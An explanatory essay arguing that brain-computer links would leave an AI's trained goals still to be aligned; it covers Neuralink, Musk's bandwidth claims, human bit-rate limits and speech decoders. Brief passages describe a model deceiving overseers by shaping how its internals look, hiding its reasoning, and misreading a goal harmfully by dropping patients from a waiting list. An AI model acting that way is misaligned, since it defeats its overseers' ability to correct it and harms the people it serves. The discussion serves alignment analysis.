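# Why merging with AI would still leave the AI's goals to be aligned

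## What merging with AI means and why some say it does not solve alignment

Merging with AI is a proposal to join people to AI systems, usually through a device in or on the brain, so closely that person and machine count as one agent. Its advocates, many of them technology entrepreneurs, expect AI to surpass human ability in most fields, and they hope that people who merge with it will not fall behind or come to harm.

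Some objections to merging with AI are practical, since the surgery carries risks and the hardware is still crude. Another objection concerns alignment, the work of making an AI system's goals match what the people it serves want. Anyone who merges with an AI system merges with something a company has already trained, including whatever goals the training produced. If this objection is right, the alignment problem would still have to be solved inside the merged system.

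### The parts of a coupled system

A brain-computer interface is a device that records brain activity and turns it into signals for a machine. Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down in an accident, received one in January 2024 from Neuralink, a company that Elon Musk founded. According to Vance's *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine cover story, a surgeon removed a circular piece of Arbaugh's skull, and a robot sewed fine threads lined with electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. The electrodes pick up electrical signals from nearby neurons, and the implant sends them wirelessly to a computer. Software called a decoder converts the recorded activity into words, movements or commands, which lets Arbaugh move a cursor by thinking about where it should go.

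Some designs can stimulate the brain to change its activity as well as record it, an ability engineers call write access. Subsense, a start-up in Palo Alto, wants to do both without surgery. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that charged nanoparticles would enter the brain through the nose, and a cap with magnetic coils would use them to read or stimulate neurons. The company is still experimenting on mice, and the cap it showed in September 2026 was a nonfunctional mock-up.

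Write access matters for safety because a device that only records gives the software information about the person, while write access also lets the software act on the person. The pseudonymous blogger niplav adds in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* that people have long practice in resisting manipulation through speech, but that nothing in human history has prepared the brain for hostile signals at the level of neurons.

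The AI at the other end of the link is a model that its builders train, rather than writing out rules for what it should do. They set up a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, and run it on examples or tasks. They score the results and repeatedly shift the weights a little towards better scores. The weights this process produces determine how the model responds after training.

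An AI model's goal is the set of outcomes that its behaviour tends to bring about across situations. A model can have a goal in this sense without feelings or conscious wishes, and the goal may differ from the one its builders intended. Suppose engineers score a video feed on how long people watch, because they assume people watch what they enjoy. The feed may come to favour whatever people cannot stop watching, including videos they later regret. The feed's goal is then watching time, and aligning it would mean making it favour what people enjoy, as the engineers intended.

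A person, an interface and a model together form a coupled system, in which only the model is the AI component. Popular accounts tend to confuse the system with this component. Vance, for example, writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain", but the surgeon implanted electrodes and a transmitter. If Arbaugh uses his cursor to open a chatbot, the chatbot runs on a company's servers with the same weights as it does for someone using a mouse.

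### A short history of the proposal

In a 2017 article for The Conversation, the roboticist Michael Milford traces the idea of merging with AI to J. C. R. Licklider and others, who speculated about "man-computer symbiosis" in the middle of the twentieth century. The modern version owes much to the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) survey proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains. They summarise the path Kurzweil laid out, from brain-computer interfaces to tiny robots in the brain that raise intelligence, and finally to uploading, the transfer of a mind to a computer. They also report that Kurzweil thought connecting brains directly to computers would let humans keep pace with AGI for only a couple of additional decades, because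 the electronic part of the hybrid would come to dwarf the biological part. Later advocates rarely repeat this concession. Kurzweil still favours the merger, and in September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense.

In *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the date when humans would merge with AI was a popular topic in Silicon Valley. He thought the merger had already begun, citing phones that direct what people do and feeds that determine how they feel. He wrote that it could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot, and called it "probably our best-case scenario". Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs, which works on brain interfaces.

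Musk named "a symbiosis with artificial intelligence" as Neuralink's long-term aspiration in an interview for Axios' *Elon Musk*, and said he wanted to keep governments and large corporations from holding a monopoly on intelligence. Olson (2026), in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price*, reports another of his reasons, that implants will help humans keep pace with superintelligent systems that might go awry. Much of his case depends on bandwidth, the rate at which a brain and a computer can exchange information.

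The most recent campaigner for merging with AI is D. Scott Phoenix, an entrepreneur who spent years building AI and who spoke at the TED conference in Vancouver in 2026. The Center for Genetics and Society (2026) reports that he told the audience a colleague would get a brain chip first and those who held out would eventually give in, as they did with smartphones. TED describes his talk, *Why humans should merge with AI*, as an argument from evolutionary biology that people need to "eat the AI".

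Most of these reasons concern ability or power, and only Altman's concerns goals. A person coupled to a model with bad goals might still keep pace with AI, compete with a colleague who has an implant, or break a monopoly.

### Three proposals under one name

Claims about merging with AI are hard to judge partly because writers use "merging" for proposals that have little in common. niplav adopts a useful division of these proposals into enhancement, merging proper and alignment aid.

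Enhancement means improving the abilities of the human mind itself. niplav's examples include looking up a fact mid-conversation and holding eleven items in working memory instead of the usual seven or so. Olson mentions that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's effort to build superintelligence, wants to delay having children until a device like Neuralink's can augment their intelligence. None of this requires a powerful AI model. Smarter people might well be better at aligning AI systems, but niplav, Sotala and Yampolskiy worry that they might also be better at building dangerous ones.

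Merging in the strict sense joins a person to an AI system so that the two act as one. This is what Altman and Phoenix mean by merging and what Musk means by symbiosis. The objection that merging does not solve alignment is about this kind of merging.

Alignment aid uses brain data to help align an AI system that remains separate from the person. In one scheme that niplav describes, the system shows a person a set of possible outcomes, the interface records how desirable the person finds each, and the system searches for ways to reach the outcomes that scored highest. The person becomes part of the system's reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour. The scheme starts from the assumption that the AI needs aligning and offers better data for aligning it.

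Evidence for one of these is easily mistaken for evidence for another. Arbaugh's control of a cursor shows that a device can read intended movements well enough to be useful, but it doesn't show whether a person and a superhuman model would share goals.

niplav's main complaint is that merging proper has no worked-out description. The blogger searched for one, asked on two forums where alignment researchers gather, and found no publicly written account of what it would mean for a human to merge with an AI system. The fullest case on offer was a 2017 essay by the writer Tim Urban, which rests on the thought that the AI "would be me". So niplav tried to fill in the details. The human might supply values, as in the reward scheme. The human might supply thinking, for example by taking over long-term planning while the AI handles short-term steps. Or the human might be able to overwrite the AI's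 choices.

After reviewing these options, niplav concluded that most merger proposals would just let people interact with AI systems faster. A person at a keyboard could do anything to an AI system that a person with an implant could, such as give it feedback or inspect its workings, only more slowly. If no one knows how to make an AI system safe by interacting with it, interacting faster will not solve that problem.

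This criticism has limits. niplav wrote in 2021, disclaimed expertise in both neuroscience and alignment, and treated AI systems as strict maximisers of some quantity, which trained models may not be. A vague proposal can also turn out to have a good version. The proposal to leave long-term planning to a human is fairly specific, and it might make the AI component less dangerous, but only because engineers would have built a different component that does not plan far ahead.

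### Altman's "one team"

In his post, Altman describes the result that advocates of merging want. He argues that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, since only one can be. He concludes that people should want a single team in which every member cares about the well-being of all the others.

Most people who worry about AI would accept the team that Altman's post describes. But an AI system that reliably cares about everyone's well-being, in the sense that its behaviour tends to promote it, is already aligned, and the post gives no mechanism for achieving that. Altman himself says the conflict arises because the two sides have incompatible aims. A physical connection between them would not change those aims. Friendship would not either, since a person's fondness for a chatbot does not alter the chatbot's weights.

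Altman's evidence that the merge is under way also gives some reason to doubt that merging would align the AI's goals. Altman writes that the algorithms behind phones and feeds optimise for what their creators tell them to optimise for, in ways that no human could figure out, and admits to having "a very hard time resisting" them. People in this position are closely coupled to software whose objective someone else chose, and they often act on that objective instead of their own. The post is a short statement of hope, though. Altman ends it by calling for the world to take the subject more seriously, and treats what a successful merge would look like as something that people have yet to figure out.

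Someone might defend Altman by arguing that if humans and AI cannot survive without each other, each has a stake in the other's welfare. Phoenix's description of their merger as "the next major transition" suggests this defence. Biologists use "major transition" for an event in which separate organisms became parts of a larger one. In the standard example, two microbes fused to form the complex cell.

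The comparison is less reassuring than it seems, because "Eat the AI" assumes that humans will be the host. One of the two microbes became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy and can no longer live on its own. Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg, whose work appears in Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual*, use the same example and suggest that humans could end up as subcomponents of an entity that AI coordinates. They also think it is hard to predict whether such a transition would be adaptive.

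### The argument in steps

The objection is easier to test with its premises laid out, each with the finding that would overturn it.

1. The AI component of a coupled system is a trained model. A design that enlarged the mind without adding such a model would be an exception. Sotala and Yampolskiy consider a prosthetic extension of the brain that uses the brain's own architecture and integrates with it gradually, and they think that a person extended in this way might keep their original values. Nobody has built one, and people who talk of linking brains to today's AI systems are proposing something else.

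2. Training gives the model its dispositions, meaning what it tends to do across situations. To refute this, someone would have to show that a model has no tendencies of its own and that its behaviour follows entirely from what the user sends it. Users' instructions plainly do make a large difference. Yet two models with different training can respond differently to the same instruction.

3. A link carries signals between the brain and the model, and does not by itself change those dispositions. A link whose signals continually adjusted the weights towards what the user wants would be a counterexample, and niplav's reward scheme could be developed into one. But adjusting weights in response to a score is training. Someone would still have to decide which brain signals count as approval and check what the model had learned from them.

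4. Nothing guarantees that the dispositions match what the user wants. This premise falls if ordinary training turns out to produce well-aligned models reliably. Merging would then be safe in this respect, though the credit would belong to the training. As niplav remarks, using a brain-computer interface to align an AI that is already aligned is trivial.

5. Therefore someone must still align the model, whether or not a brain is attached to it.

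The argument depends mostly on the claim about dispositions, which is easy to overstate. Training fixes how a model responds to its inputs, not a list of actions, and it can produce a strong tendency to do what the user asks. A brain link to such a model could work very well. But the tendency to obey requests in the spirit the user intended is itself a product of training, so an advocate who cites an obedient model as proof that merging works has assumed that the alignment work succeeded.

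The conclusion is also limited to the model. An advocate of merging can accept every step of the argument and still hold that the person's intentions govern the pair as a whole, so that the model's goals matter no more than a limb's reflexes do. Whether that reply works depends on how much of the pair's behaviour the person can direct.

Musk seems to treat the model's goals as a separate task from merging. In an October 2026 interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, which appeared in Chinese as Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he was asked for the most important principle of alignment. He named the pursuit of truth, along with a curiosity about the universe that developers should build deep into the system, and warned against training a model to accept contradictory claims as true. In a December interview with Tablet magazine, also published in Chinese by Huxiu, he argued that people should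 keep values such as freedom of thought and speech and find a way to instil them in AI. These proposals concern what to train into a model and don't involve an implant.

Milford made an early version of the objection in the 2017 article, a week after Musk had suggested that people might avoid irrelevance by becoming cyborgs. Milford wrote that people trust a calculator because it always does precisely what they want, but that plugging into a deep-learning system is different because even its makers struggle to explain how it works. Milford imagines an airport guard whose implant scans thousands of faces and flags security risks. Learned image classifiers can fail badly when a picture changes by less than one per cent, so the implant could give the guard a weakness that human eyes do not have and that an attacker could exploit.

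Trust is also needed in the other direction, because the machine must interpret the person's thoughts while filtering out passing impulses and unconscious biases, and someone has to decide which thoughts those are. Milford's article is more about errors and bias than about goals, so it only partly supports the objection. It does establish the general pattern that a person who connects to a learned system takes on whatever that system picked up in training.

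### What a close link might still add

Merging could still help with alignment, even though it moves the work elsewhere. A person whose link showed the AI component's reasoning as it happened might notice a bad plan sooner than someone reading a report afterwards. niplav takes this possibility seriously, noting that an overseer could spot undesirable steps in real time, such as attempts to conceal part of the reasoning. Faster and better-informed researchers might also make quicker progress on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

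niplav doubts that the gain would last. If an interface makes a person twice as fast at supervising and the next model is twice as capable, the advantage has gone. This arithmetic is rough, because an overseer need not match a model's speed to catch a dangerous plan and may only need to see the right step. A temporary advantage could matter too, if it came while researchers were still working out how to align the models. After collecting the arguments, niplav raised an estimate of the value of such research by a factor of about 1.5, and still ranked it below direct work on interpretability.

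The channel that helps the overseer could also mislead them, because a capable model that had learned how people read its inner workings might arrange them to give a false impression. According to niplav, this could happen even without write access. Commercial pressure may also push people out of the pair. Once models outperform people at most of a task, the person slows the work down, and companies that leave the person out may win. Milford also expected less and less reason to keep humans in the loop as the technology improved.

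Sotala and Yampolskiy treat merging as a form of enhancement, which they list among the more promising medium-term proposals and conclude could help to "somewhat reduce AGI risk". They prefer uploading to brain implants because the biological part of a hybrid mind would limit its speed. However, they think even uploading would mostly gain time. In the long run, they argue, people will need to be able to guarantee the safety of AGIs that act freely. To achieve this, they favour methods that work on the AI's own values, above all teaching it human values.

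They wrote before today's language models existed, and much of their discussion concerns uploads, which nobody can make yet, but two of their points still apply. First, connecting a brain to programs very unlike it could change how the brain works and leave the person with what they call "cyborg values", distinct from ordinary human ones. The person and the AI might then come to agree because the person's values had changed. Second, however well a merger went for the people in it, they would face competition from AI systems with no human attached, and those systems would need aligning too.

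## How much of an AI's behaviour a brain link can specify

### Musk's bandwidth argument

Musk thinks people communicate with computers too slowly for AI to stay tied to what they want. In 2018 he complained that "we have a bandwidth problem" and that fingers are too slow, and he argued this at length in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. muskwiki's *human ai symbiosis*, a page that collects his statements, quotes his estimate from that interview that a person's output averages less than one bit per second over a day. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Musk said an AI might communicate at terabits (trillions of bits) per second, so talking with a human would be "like talking to a tree". He argued that if people's output rate rose dramatically, they could "better align collective human will with AI".

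Musk's remedy is more electrodes and better signal processing. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he forecasts implants that reach 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a megabit (a million bits) per second in five years.

The argument is most persuasive when Musk applies it to a well-meaning AI, which would struggle to serve people who tell it so little. A devoted assistant whose employer could send only a few words a day would get many things wrong, and a better connection would help. But this version assumes that the assistant already wants to serve. If it had other goals, a better connection would bring it more messages without giving it any more reason to act on them.

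A brain link carries one person's signals, so it can't by itself convey what Musk calls the "collective human will". Even if everyone had a link, somebody would still have to decide how to combine millions of people's wishes when they conflict.

### What a bit measures

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, defined the information in a message by how improbable the message was. As *Interactive Inference* (2025) gives the formula, a message x carries

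I(x) = −log₂ P(x)

bits, where P(x) is the probability of the message before it arrives. The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit, and a choice among eight equally likely options carries three. A message that the receiver was certain to get carries none.

Real channels are noisy, so what arrives may differ from what the sender sent. *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception* sets out Shannon's measure for this case:

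R = [U(X) − U(X|Y)] / t

Here X is the message sent, Y is the signal received, U is uncertainty in bits and t is time in seconds. The rate R is how much uncertainty about the message the received signal removes each second. Channel capacity is the highest R possible on a given channel.

These formulas don't depend on what the messages are about or what happens after they arrive. A link that reliably carries either "stop" or "go" once a second has a capacity of one bit per second, even if the receiving machine ignores both. Capacity measures how much a person can send, so a high capacity is not evidence that the receiving system shares the person's goals.

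The formulas also take the list of possible messages as given. *A theoretical framework for brain–computer interfaces*, which derives formal limits on what such devices can decode, treats an intention as one of a fixed number of categories. In a cursor test, the categories are the targets on the screen. If an AI system writes 1,024 plans that are equally likely to be picked, a person who picks one sends ten bits, but might have preferred a plan the system didn't include.

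### How fast implants and people are

Cursor control has improved a good deal. In 2017, three volunteers in a Stanford study reached between 1.4 and 3.7 bits per second (Popular Science, *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*). By July 2024, Noland Arbaugh had reached 9.51 with only 15 per cent of his electrodes active (ElonX, *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*). A Neuralink participant set the current record of 11.32 in 2026. The score reflects how quickly and accurately a person selects targets, but laboratories use different tasks, so comparisons between them are rough (Antipov, 2026, *Рекорд мозга. Neuralink заявила*).

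Even so, the best implant users are now about as fast as people with a mouse. Neuralink puts ordinary mouse use at 8 to 10 bits per second, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), while *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* found about 5 to 6 on a different test. Musk's forecast has a few years left, but the record has risen by less than a fifth since he made it, and the next step he named was 100 bits per second.

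In October 2026 Neuralink announced that a participant with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, had produced 75 words per minute with its speech implant in the first week of use. 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) reports that the decoder had a vocabulary of 125,000 words and got about one word in 17 wrong. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that another man with ALS has used an implant from the University of California, Davis, independently for two years with 99 per cent accuracy and works full time.

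The user's own speed may limit further progress. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Zheng and Meister, two neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, estimate that almost every kind of human behaviour proceeds at about 10 bits per second. They consider how many different things a person could do in a given time, counting only differences that matter to the task. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters. Meister explained the figure to The Transmitter by saying that a typist could produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second.

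The same calculation gives 13 bits per second for a speaker at 160 words a minute and about 6 for the Neuralink participant at 75 words a minute. Musk's daily average also looks reasonable by this calculation, since one bit per second for 24 hours would come to roughly 17,000 words.

Slow fingers and tongues do not seem to explain the limit, because people are also slow at tasks that mostly involve looking and remembering. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solves it blindfolded from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and one champion took in his in 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. Champions who memorise shuffled decks of cards manage about 18 bits per second. By comparison, the light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second.

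Zheng and Meister conclude that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and that he could just use a telephone instead of a brain link. They call the belief that the link would be faster "the Musk illusion". They say people feel as if they could have about a thousand thoughts at once because they could have any one of them in the next second.

The figure of 10 bits per second is rough. The same paper's table includes estimates of 28 to 45 for reading and 39 for speech. Some of the spread comes from what researchers count. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025) cites about 39 for speech when they count sounds and about 13 when they count words. But every estimate in the table is below 100, and Musk forecasts a million.

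Critics have mostly objected to what the estimate leaves out. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told Zimmer (2024) that including the signals people use unconsciously to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle of Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, estimates how much is left out. Angle considers 14 groups of joints, gives each ten possible positions and samples them ten times a second. Even this crude description of posture takes about 465 bits per second.

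Angle has a commercial reason to defend fast implants, so his concessions carry some weight. He is willing to accept a rate of 10 to 50 bits per second for decisions, and says an implant with complete access to someone's thoughts could send everything the person wanted to do over a 1959 telephone modem. He wants high data rates for two other reasons. A device must record the brain in fine detail to extract even a slow stream of choices, much as a camera needs many pixels to read a short licence plate. People who have lost their sight or movement also want to see and move again, and a verbal summary or a robot helper cannot replace that.

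These are good reasons to build better implants, but they lend little support to Musk's argument about AI. An AI system can't learn which future someone prefers from the signals that keep them upright. A faster device also doesn't make its user decide faster. Paradromics reports that its device exceeded 200 bits per second in benchmark tests, which is 10 to 20 times the rates in BrainGate's and Neuralink's human trials. This measures how much information the hardware can collect, and a person choosing what to say would use only a small part of that capacity.

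Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, is more open to Musk's view. All the existing measurements come from people acting through ordinary bodies, so the brain might contain a faster stream of plans that nobody has yet measured. A good enough implant could also pick up things the user never chose to send, such as emotions, errors the user has noticed, and words under consideration, and software could use these to predict what the user will do. However, people consider words that they then reject, and prepare actions that they then cancel. Jiang therefore distinguishes what a device records and what software can decode from what the person has selected and confirmed. Only confirmed signals are instructions, and as hardware improves, confirming them takes up a growing share of the time.

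If Zheng and Meister are even roughly right, people can instruct an AI system only as fast as they can make decisions, and a higher-bandwidth brain link won't raise that limit. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass it", though he added that nobody really knows why the limit exists.

### What a short instruction leaves open

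Suppose an AI system is about to carry out a plan with 200 independent yes-or-no choices. The plan has 2²⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with 61 digits. In one second, the system's user can send an instruction of about ten bits, which can narrow the versions down by a factor of 1,024. That leaves 2¹⁹⁰ versions, a number with 58 digits, and the system's own dispositions determine which one it carries out.

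A user who kept giving instructions at 10 bits per second could settle all 200 choices in 20 seconds, but only if they knew what the choices were and had a view on every one. Any serious project would also involve many more choices. If the system made 1,000 such choices a second, the user could settle at most one per cent of them. A megabit cable wouldn't change that percentage, because the user would still be deciding at the same speed.

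The danger is smaller than the number of open choices suggests, because most of them will not matter to the user, such as which of two equivalent phrases appears in a report or which of two identical servers runs a program. The danger comes from the few choices that the user would care about but didn't think to mention, and sending more bits over the link does not help to find those.

Angle describes an imaginary carnival game in which the player throws a basketball at the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and at the right hoop when it shows a dog. The decision carries one bit per picture, while the throw takes vision, balance and touch. Angle uses the game to argue that an experience is worth more than its bits, but the game also shows how little a person might contribute to a coupled system. If a robot throws the ball for a paralysed player, the player supplies only "left" or "right".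 The robot's software determines how hard to throw and what to do if a child runs in front of the hoop.

### How a short command can convey a whole goal

An advocate of merging can reply that people don't spell out every choice when they give instructions. A passenger who says "take me home" has settled where hundreds of turns and lane changes should lead, and a chief executive can direct thousands of people with a short memo. Jiang explains that a short sentence can convey a great deal because the speaker and the listener already share a language, a history and a situation, so the speaker only has to point to part of what they share. Zheng and Meister rely on the same effect when they suggest that a paralysed person could direct a robot with the words "Siri: sip beer". So ten bits per second might be plenty if the person uses them to state goals and leaves the details to the machine.

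The reply is right about how people communicate, and Shannon's formula shows that this depends on what the listener already expects. The number of bits needed to single out a plan is −log₂ of the probability the listener gave it beforehand. A listener with no expectations considers all 2²⁰⁰ versions equally likely and needs 200 bits to identify the right one. A listener who knows the speaker well may have already narrowed the field to about 1,000 versions, and then ten bits are enough. The other 190 bits come from the listener's existing idea of what the speaker would want.

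A taxi driver gets most of those bits from living in the same society as the passenger and from wanting to arrive safely. An AI model gets them from its training, which gives it a prior, meaning what it treats as likely before the user's signal arrives. Suppose a hospital manager tells two differently trained models to shorten the waiting list. One arranges extra clinics, while the other removes every patient who has failed to answer a letter. Both shorten the list. The manager had the same intention and sent the same signal over the same link each time, so the difference must come from how each model filled in what the signal left out.

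A short command conveys a whole goal only if the listener already interprets it as the speaker would. Getting an AI system to interpret commands that way is a large part of aligning it.

The manager can object after seeing what happened to the list. Correction is a safeguard when mistakes are visible and reversible, and a faster link would make it a little quicker. But it doesn't help with mistakes the manager never notices, and it may not undo the harm to a patient who has already missed an operation.

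### What a faster link is still worth

As niplav pointed out, a model that becomes twice as capable cancels a twofold gain in a person's speed. A fixed k-fold gain therefore lasts for log₂ k doublings in capability. If a person could use the full capacity of a link that carries a megabit per second, they would communicate 100,000 times faster than at 10 bits per second, and the gain would last almost 17 doublings. "Capability" has no agreed unit, so this calculation is only illustrative, but a lead of that size would be useful.

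The human limit makes the likely factor much smaller. Zimmer cites a study of 168,000 volunteers who typed 51 words a minute on average, or about 4 bits per second. A clear speaker conveys 13 bits per second, which is a threefold gain, or about one and a half doublings, and a microphone already provides it. *Leverage Laws* (2026), which analyses how people work with AI agents, puts the natural ceiling for spoken input at around 20 bits per second and notes that dictation tools are already close to it. People cannot repeat the gain once they reach their own limit, but AI developers can keep improving their models.

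The benefit is far larger for someone who cannot speak or type, because an implant may take them from almost no communication to something near ordinary conversation. That is an excellent reason to make implants, but it concerns access to computers in general and would hold with or without AI.

A constant factor can also matter to someone supervising an AI system. Suppose a harmful plan leaves 50 traces scattered at random through a long record of the system's work. An overseer who can read one per cent of the record has about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one trace. Reading twice as fast, and so covering two per cent, raises that chance to about 64 per cent. A company could reasonably pay a lot for that improvement. niplav accepts that more interaction can be valuable in this way, but thinks it should be a second line of defence, added to a model that is already well disposed.

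Reading a record, however, depends on the flow of information from the machine to the person, and Musk mainly wanted to speed up the flow in the other direction. An implant that only records brain activity doesn't help with reading. According to *Leverage Laws*, communication from AI to people has much more room for improvement anyway, because a system can show a diagram or a dashboard instead of paragraphs of text. Better displays might therefore improve oversight more than additional electrodes would.

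An emergency stop takes only one bit, but it has to arrive quickly. Paradromics reports a total delay of 11 milliseconds at 100 bits per second. Saving a fraction of a second could prevent an injury from a robot arm, but it would make little difference to a plan that unfolds over weeks. In either case, the command works only if the machine obeys it.

Because people decide slowly, much of any further gain in speed has to come from software that anticipates their decisions. Neuralink has already shown a mode in which, as Antipov describes it, the system tries to identify from brain activity which object the user wants and moves the cursor straight there, without the user steering it.

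## How software guesses what the user intends

Software that anticipates a person's decisions guesses them partly from the signals it receives and partly from its prior, which is what it expected before receiving those signals. The two can conflict. Speech implants already guess which word their user is trying to say. Newer systems also guess what users would like to reply, or which object they want a robot arm to pick up.

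### From brain activity to words

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes the speech implant from the University of California, Davis. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of a man's motor cortex that controls the muscles of speech. ALS has left him unable to speak clearly, but his brain still produces the commands when he tries. Every 20 milliseconds, the software receives two measurements from each electrode, or 512 numbers in total. One is how often the voltage crosses a threshold, a sign that a nearby neuron has fired, and the other is the signal's power in the frequencies where firing shows up.

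Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network turns the latest numbers into probabilities for silence and for each of the 39 phonemes of American English, the units of sound that distinguish one word from another. Often, no phoneme is clearly the most likely. "No" and "now" differ only in the vowel, for example, and the brain activity behind similar vowels may look much alike.

A language model then searches a vocabulary of 125,000 words for sequences that fit the phonemes and are likely in English. The model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text which words tend to follow which. When the man finishes a sentence, a large language model of the kind behind chatbots rescores the leading candidates, and the system displays the one with the highest score. It can also read the sentence aloud in a synthetic copy of his voice from before his illness. With the newest decoder, he typically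 waits about 1.8 seconds for the final text. The language models take about 1.6 seconds of that, and the network that interprets his brain activity takes less than a tenth of a second.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, describes how the signal and the prior combine:

P(word | signal) ∝ P(signal | word) × P(word)

The left side is the probability that the user meant a particular word, given the recorded signal. P(signal | word) is how probable that signal would be if the user were trying to say the word. P(word) is the word's prior probability, which the language model estimates from the rest of the sentence. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results must finally be rescaled so that they add up to one.

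Suppose a man starts to say "call the doctor", then changes his mind and tries to say "no". The signal favours "no" over "now" by 0.6 to 0.4. But people often follow "call the doctor" with "now", so the language model's prior favours "now" by 0.8 to 0.2. Multiplying the two gives 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for "now" and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for "no". After rescaling, "now" has a probability of 0.32 / 0.44, or about 0.73. The system therefore produces "call the doctor now", although the man wanted to cancel the call.

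Removing the prior because of such cases would be a mistake. If the language model's figures are accurate, a speaker who produces this signal in this context means "now" 73 per cent of the time. A decoder that ignored the prior would be wrong nearly three times out of four. The prior makes the system more accurate on average, and the remaining errors mostly affect people who want to say something unusual.

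A clearer signal can outweigh the prior. In the example, the prior favours "now" by four to one, so the signal must favour "no" by more than four to one to make "no" more probable. If the signal favours "no" by 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to one, the probability of "no" rises to 0.83.

The vocabulary is also part of the prior, since a word outside it has a probability of zero. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a review of implants, reports that an earlier speech system, working at 62 words per minute, got 9.1 per cent of words wrong when choosing among 50 words and 23.8 per cent wrong when choosing among 125,000. The short list helped only because the user kept to it. If someone attempts a word that is not on the list, however clearly, the system will output a different one. The Davis system has a spelling mode for such words, in which the man attempts to say the letters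 one at a time.

### How often the words are right

The Davis implant's 99 per cent accuracy, or 99.2 with the newest decoder, comes from a test in which the man repeated sentences from a screen. He managed about 31 words a minute when he tried to speak aloud. Mouthing the words silently tired him less and raised his speed to about 50 words a minute, but lowered the accuracy to 96.5 per cent.

Ordinary conversation is harder. The man produced 183,060 sentences at home over nearly two years and rated each one. The system got 53.3 per cent of them completely right, and he corrected another 12.9 per cent. He rated 26.1 per cent as mostly correct, by which he meant that at least about two thirds of the words were right, and the remaining 7.7 per cent as incorrect. His sentences averaged 11 words. At 96.5 per cent accuracy, about two thirds of such sentences should have been perfect if errors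 fell at random, so the system did somewhat worse in conversation than in the test. This may be partly because he strung several sentences together. He also judged strictly, marking a sentence down for a missing plural.

Neuralink's figure of about one wrong word in 17 is harder to interpret because, as 凤凰网 points out, it comes from one participant and the company has not said what kind of task he was doing. Neuralink plans to enrol about six people, and the trial's main purpose is to check that the device is safe.

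Because the language model favours likely English, many mistakes read like something a person might say. The Davis user marked the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as only mostly correct. Listeners may miss errors in fluent sentences like this that they would have noticed if the output were nonsense.

The man's main protection is that he sees the text before the computer reads it aloud, and can correct it with his eyes or a cursor. He corrected just over a quarter of the sentences that came out wrong, changing about one word in eight in those he corrected. He left the others partly because the correction tool did not exist for the first seven months, and probably because many of the mistakes were too small to bother with. Correcting also takes effort, so a tired user will let some errors through.

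Even so, the implant is worth using. His alternatives were an expert interpreter or a mouse he moved with his head, and neither gave him more than seven words a minute. The implant gives him 56 on average, and he chose it as his main way of communicating.

### Decoding sounds instead of words

The same man has also used a system with no list of words. In *An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis*, Wairagkar and colleagues (2025) turned the signals from his 256 electrodes directly into a voice. *A neural brain implant provides near instantaneous speech* explains that Wairagkar designed the device to produce sounds, not words, in real time. The delay is about 10 milliseconds, which is too short for the software to wait for the rest of a sentence and pick its most likely reading.

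This design keeps information that text leaves out. According to Scientific American, the system detected which word the man was stressing and adjusted the voice's tone to match. *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces*, a review of the field, adds that the system picked up how fast he meant to speak and stayed quiet when he coughed or other people were talking.

The voice is much harder to understand than the text, however. The Digital Speaker's *From Thought to Sound in 10ms*, a blog post about the study, reports that people who wrote down what they heard got 43.75 per cent of the words wrong. The figure for his unaided speech was 96.43 per cent. When listeners only had to match what they heard to one of a few given sentences, they made no mistakes.

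The difference between those two tests shows how much a prior contributes. The sounds in both came from the same device, and listeners understood them perfectly once they had a short list of possibilities. Without a language model in the device, the listener has to guess, which has the advantage that a nurse who is unsure whether she heard "no" or "now" can ask. We can't attribute the whole gap between the voice and the text to the language model, since the voice system also had to work much faster. But both systems used the same electrodes in the same man, and most people would choose the text system because it guesses for them.

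### When the prior writes the whole sentence

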